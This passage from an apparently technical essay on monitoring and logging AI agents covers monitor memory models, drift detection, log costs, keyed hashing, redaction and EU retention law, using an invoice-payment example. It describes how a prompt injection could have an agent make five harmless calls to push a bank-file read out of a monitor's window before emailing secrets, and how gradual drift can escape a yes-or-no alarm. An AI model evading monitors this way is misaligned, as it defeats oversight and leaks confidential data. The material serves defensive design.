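An engineer can trade one kind of error for the other, but eliminating both requires a more detailed log. For example, if the log doesn't name people, the monitor can catch step 6 only by blocking every approval.

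More detail helps only if it separates histories that the policy treats differently. Logging arguments reduces false denials under FLOW, because Prep can now email colleagues, and can email outsiders until it opens the bank file. Logging people does not help with FLOW, since Dana is behind both emails. A company whose only rule is APPROVAL could log arguments without logging people.

The "exact" in the last row holds only if the dependencies are accurate. A tracker that follows only copied values can miss violations of FLOW, and one that infers dependencies from system calls, like Tether, can cause false denials. Finer detail can still allow much more legitimate work, as FORGE's per-argument policy did.

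### Remembering a set or a short window

A monitor usually decides from a summary instead of searching the whole log, so it can't use details that the summary leaves out. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record which events have happened, but not in what order or how often. Such a monitor, called a shallow-history automaton, has the set *H* of past events as its state, and each new event *a* changes *H* to *H* ∪ {*a*}. With 20 event types, the set fits in 20 bits, one per type, however long the run lasts.

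Such an automaton can enforce the Chinese Wall, and Fong showed that it can enforce three other well-known kinds of rule:

- Low-water-mark: a program that reads untrustworthy data may no longer change more trustworthy files.
- One-out-of-*k*: a program must stay within the permissions of one of *k* profiles, such as browser, editor or shell.
- Assured pipelines: each processing step on a document may follow only certain other steps, for example create, check, publish.

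An automaton that stores only the set of past actions can't enforce some rules about order. Fong's proof uses a policy that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. After *a* and *b* in either order, the automaton's state is {*a*, *b*}, but the policy permits *c* next only if *a* came first. The rule "release a payment only if someone has reviewed it since its last edit" has the same problem. The set is the same whether the review came before or after the edit, but the rule permits the release only if the review came after.

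A monitor can handle that rule by erasing the review from its memory whenever somebody edits the payment. Fong also analysed automata that erase events in this way and found that they can enforce more policies. But no such automaton can enforce certain safety properties, because there are too few sets to represent all the histories that matter.

These results depend on what counts as an event. If each event includes its position in the run, the set of past events is the complete history, and the automaton can enforce every safety property. The Dogwood rule for running totals uses positions this way. The 20-bit figure also applies only if events record their type and no other details. DUTY has to distinguish people and payments, but one bit for each combination of 50 people and 1,000 open payments still takes only about 6 kilobytes.

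*Execution Monitoring Enforcement Under Memory-Limitation Constraints* (Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi, 2008) instead limits the length of the remembered history. Its bounded-history automata store at most *k* events, and the simplest version stores the last *k* in order. With 20 event types, the last five events fit in 22 bits, so this memory is about the same size as the set, but it lets the monitor enforce different rules.

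| Rule | Set of past events | Last five events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside email after a read of the bank file | Yes | No, because five other calls push the read out of memory |
| No payment unless the call just before it looked up the account | No, because the set has no order | Yes |
| No release unless a review has followed the last edit | Only if the monitor erases old reviews | Only if the review was recent |
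| At most two payments in any six consecutive calls | No, because the set has no counts | Yes |

A window of the last five calls is risky for secrets, because a prompt injection could tell the agent to make five harmless calls before it sends the email, which would push the read of the bank file out of the window. The monitor could prevent this by reserving one of the five places for that read. Fong proved that a summary that separates more histories always enforces more policies, so an engineer can fix a failing rule by adding the one distinction the rule needs to the summary.

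### Drift that a yes-or-no alarm misses

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that enforcement systems cannot determine whether an agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it. Let *A*₀ be the set of runs that fit the approved behaviour, and let *g* be an alarm that equals 1 if some action in a run breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The paper's central theorem is that one cannot tell from *g* alone whether a run belongs to *A*₀.

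In the main example, a simulated agent spends 72% of its first 50 calls on safe reads and queries, but only 26% of its last 50. The share of calls that send something rises from 6% to 38%. No single call breaks a rule, so *g* is 0 in both periods. Fernandez is right that the alarm can't distinguish the two periods, so neither can anyone whose log contains only that yes-or-no signal.

The theorem does not support the conclusion about enforcement in general, because it assumes that checks only compare individual actions against fixed rules. Fernandez states that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of works this way, but Dogwood and FORGE base their decisions on earlier events. The assumption also fits poorly with Fernandez's own *Agent Control Protocol*, which scores requests partly on the agent's recent behaviour. A monitor with a counter could enforce "at most 10 of the last 50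 calls may send anything", which would stop the drift in the example.

The theorem is also too broad as written. If the approved behaviour consists of exactly those runs that trigger no alarm, then *g* identifies it perfectly, which contradicts the theorem. The proof works only if the approved behaviour includes a further condition on the run as a whole, such as a minimum share of safe calls.

Fernandez's remedy is a drift score that compares the agent's current mix of tools with a frozen record of its first 50 calls, and adds the average risk of its calls and the depth of delegation. All of this comes from ordinary log fields, so in these examples the log had enough detail but the alarm did not use it. Freezing the record is sensible because, when a detector kept updating its reference to match the agent's recent behaviour, the drift gradually became part of the reference and the score fell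 from 0.388 to 0.270 by the end of the run.

The experiments provide little evidence of how well the score would work in practice. None of the simulated agent's six tools was forbidden, so nothing could trigger the alarm. A test in the agent framework LangGraph replaced the language model with a program that picked tools according to fixed probabilities. In the main example, the drift began at step 50, but the score did not cross its threshold until step 256, which is too late to block a particular payment. None of the scenarios includes a legitimate change of work, such as a rush of payments at the end of the month, so they don't show how many false alarms the score would raise.

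### Delay, storage and copied secrets

Checking and recording each call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call for Aegis. That covers extracting the call's contents, a network round trip to the monitor, scanning for risks and applying the policy. The slowest 5% of calls took more than 14.7 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 23.1. At the median, 200 calls would add less than two seconds in total.

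Blocking harmless calls by mistake could waste more time than running the check. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set, but it also blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a run of 100 harmless calls has about a 70% chance of having at least one blocked.

The storage a log needs depends mostly on whether it includes content. A structured record like the one for step 6 takes roughly 500 bytes, so 10,000 calls a day take up less than 2 gigabytes a year. Complete prompts are much larger, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model for each call. If every call adds 5 kilobytes to the conversation, a run of 200 calls produces 1 megabyte of new text, but a log that saves every prompt in full grows by 100 megabytes.

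The more serious problem is that a detailed log becomes a second store of secrets. In the invoice run, a full log would contain the bank file in the result of step 3 and again in every later prompt that Prep sends to its model. The access rules on the bank file don't protect these copies, and engineers who aren't allowed to open the file may well have access to the log.

The label for such a log should be the join, in the label lattice, of the labels of everything it contains, here (confidential, untrusted). If an agent reads the log to find out why a payment failed, FLOW should apply to the agent as if it had read the bank file. The log also creates another opportunity for any instruction planted in the invoice to influence an agent.

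Protecting the log's integrity can also reveal information. Brömme notes that registering each record with an outside service immediately gives more precise times than registering records in batches, but exposes more metadata, such as when the company approves payments.

### What survives redaction

Nian and colleagues suggest protecting privacy through selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but acknowledge that they have not established which of these keep enough detail for an audit. The lookalike test can determine this for a particular rule. Redaction, for example, is another mask, and the rule can still be checked after redaction if no two histories that need different verdicts become identical.

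| Original | Replacement | What still works | What the log loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account 8820 | Keyed hash | Checking that a payment goes to the account in the bank file | The number itself |
| Dana, Omar | One fixed pseudonym per person | DUTY | Their names, and their roles unless the log stores them separately |
| Contents of the bank file | The label "confidential", with dependencies | FLOW | Any later judgement about whether a passage was really sensitive |
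| Amount of $12,000 | Keyed hash and the mark "above $10,000" | APPROVAL | Running totals, and any new threshold |

An ordinary hash is a poor way to hide an account number. The hash function is public, so anyone with the log can hash every possible number and look for a match. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and a computer that tries 10 million per second can test them all in ten seconds. The same attack works on the digest of an approval. Someone who knows the digest covers payment P17 in dollars can try every amount up to $100,000, to the cent, in about one second.

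A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret key *k* to the computation. If *v* is the account number, the log stores *H*ₖ(*v*). Equal values still give equal results under the same key, so the monitor can compare the account in a payment with the account from the bank file. No one can test guesses without the key. Adding a fresh random value to each hash would also hinder guessing, provided the log doesn't contain that value, but equal accounts would then give different results and the monitor couldn't match them.

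The recorder should keep the key hidden from people who read the log. Changing the key can make the monitor falsely deny a payment. If the company changes it at midnight, an approval from the evening before will no longer match a release the next morning. Keyed hashes also reveal repetition, so a reader can still tell that the company pays the same account every Friday, which may be enough to identify a landlord.

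Pseudonyms preserve DUTY only if each person has a single, unique one across all agents and sessions. If Dana appeared as "person 4" when Prep created P17 and as "person 9" when Check proposed to approve it, the monitor would count two people and miss the violation. If Dana and Omar shared a pseudonym, the monitor would block Omar's legitimate approvals.

A label can replace content for FLOW because the rule depends on the data's source, not its content. The monitor needs to record that step 3 returned confidential data and that the email depends on it. But the label must exist before the content is discarded, because nobody can later classify a record that contains neither the text nor the file's name.

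Deleting content can also conflict with a hash chain, since an auditor needs the original entry to recompute its hash. A company can avoid this by storing sensitive content outside the chain, along with a long random value, and putting only a hash of the two combined in the chained entry. After the company deletes the content and the random value, an auditor can still verify the chain, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about the content.

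### Legal duties to keep and to delete

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that deploys it, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

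As Brömme points out, these duties don't cover every agent. The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying company invoices, so Prep and Check would probably fall outside the duties. Tax and accounting rules may still require the company to keep records of the payments for years.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

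Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the company may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Both limits apply to the log of the invoice run, which identifies Dana and Omar and may contain a self-employed vendor's account number. Pseudonyms reduce the risk, but the GDPR still covers the log because the company can link each pseudonym to a person.

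The two laws are easier to reconcile than they first appear because Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of every prompt. The lookalike test can also help a company justify what it keeps. If DUTY can't be checked without a record of the person behind each call, the company has a good argument for keeping that field. Keeping the text of Prep's emails is much harder to justify if no rule or likely investigation depends on it. The test is not a legal standard, but it gives a data protection officer a more specific reason to assess than a general wish for complete logs.

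A company can then keep different parts of the log for different lengths of time. It might delete prompts and tool results after 30 days and keep structured records for six months or longer. It also has to check these periods against its rules, because the monitor can't apply a rule that depends on a deleted record. If P17 remains open for eight months and the record of its creation is deleted after six, the monitor can no longer determine whether Dana may approve it. The company can avoid this by storing the creator's pseudonym with the payment until somebody releases or cancels it.
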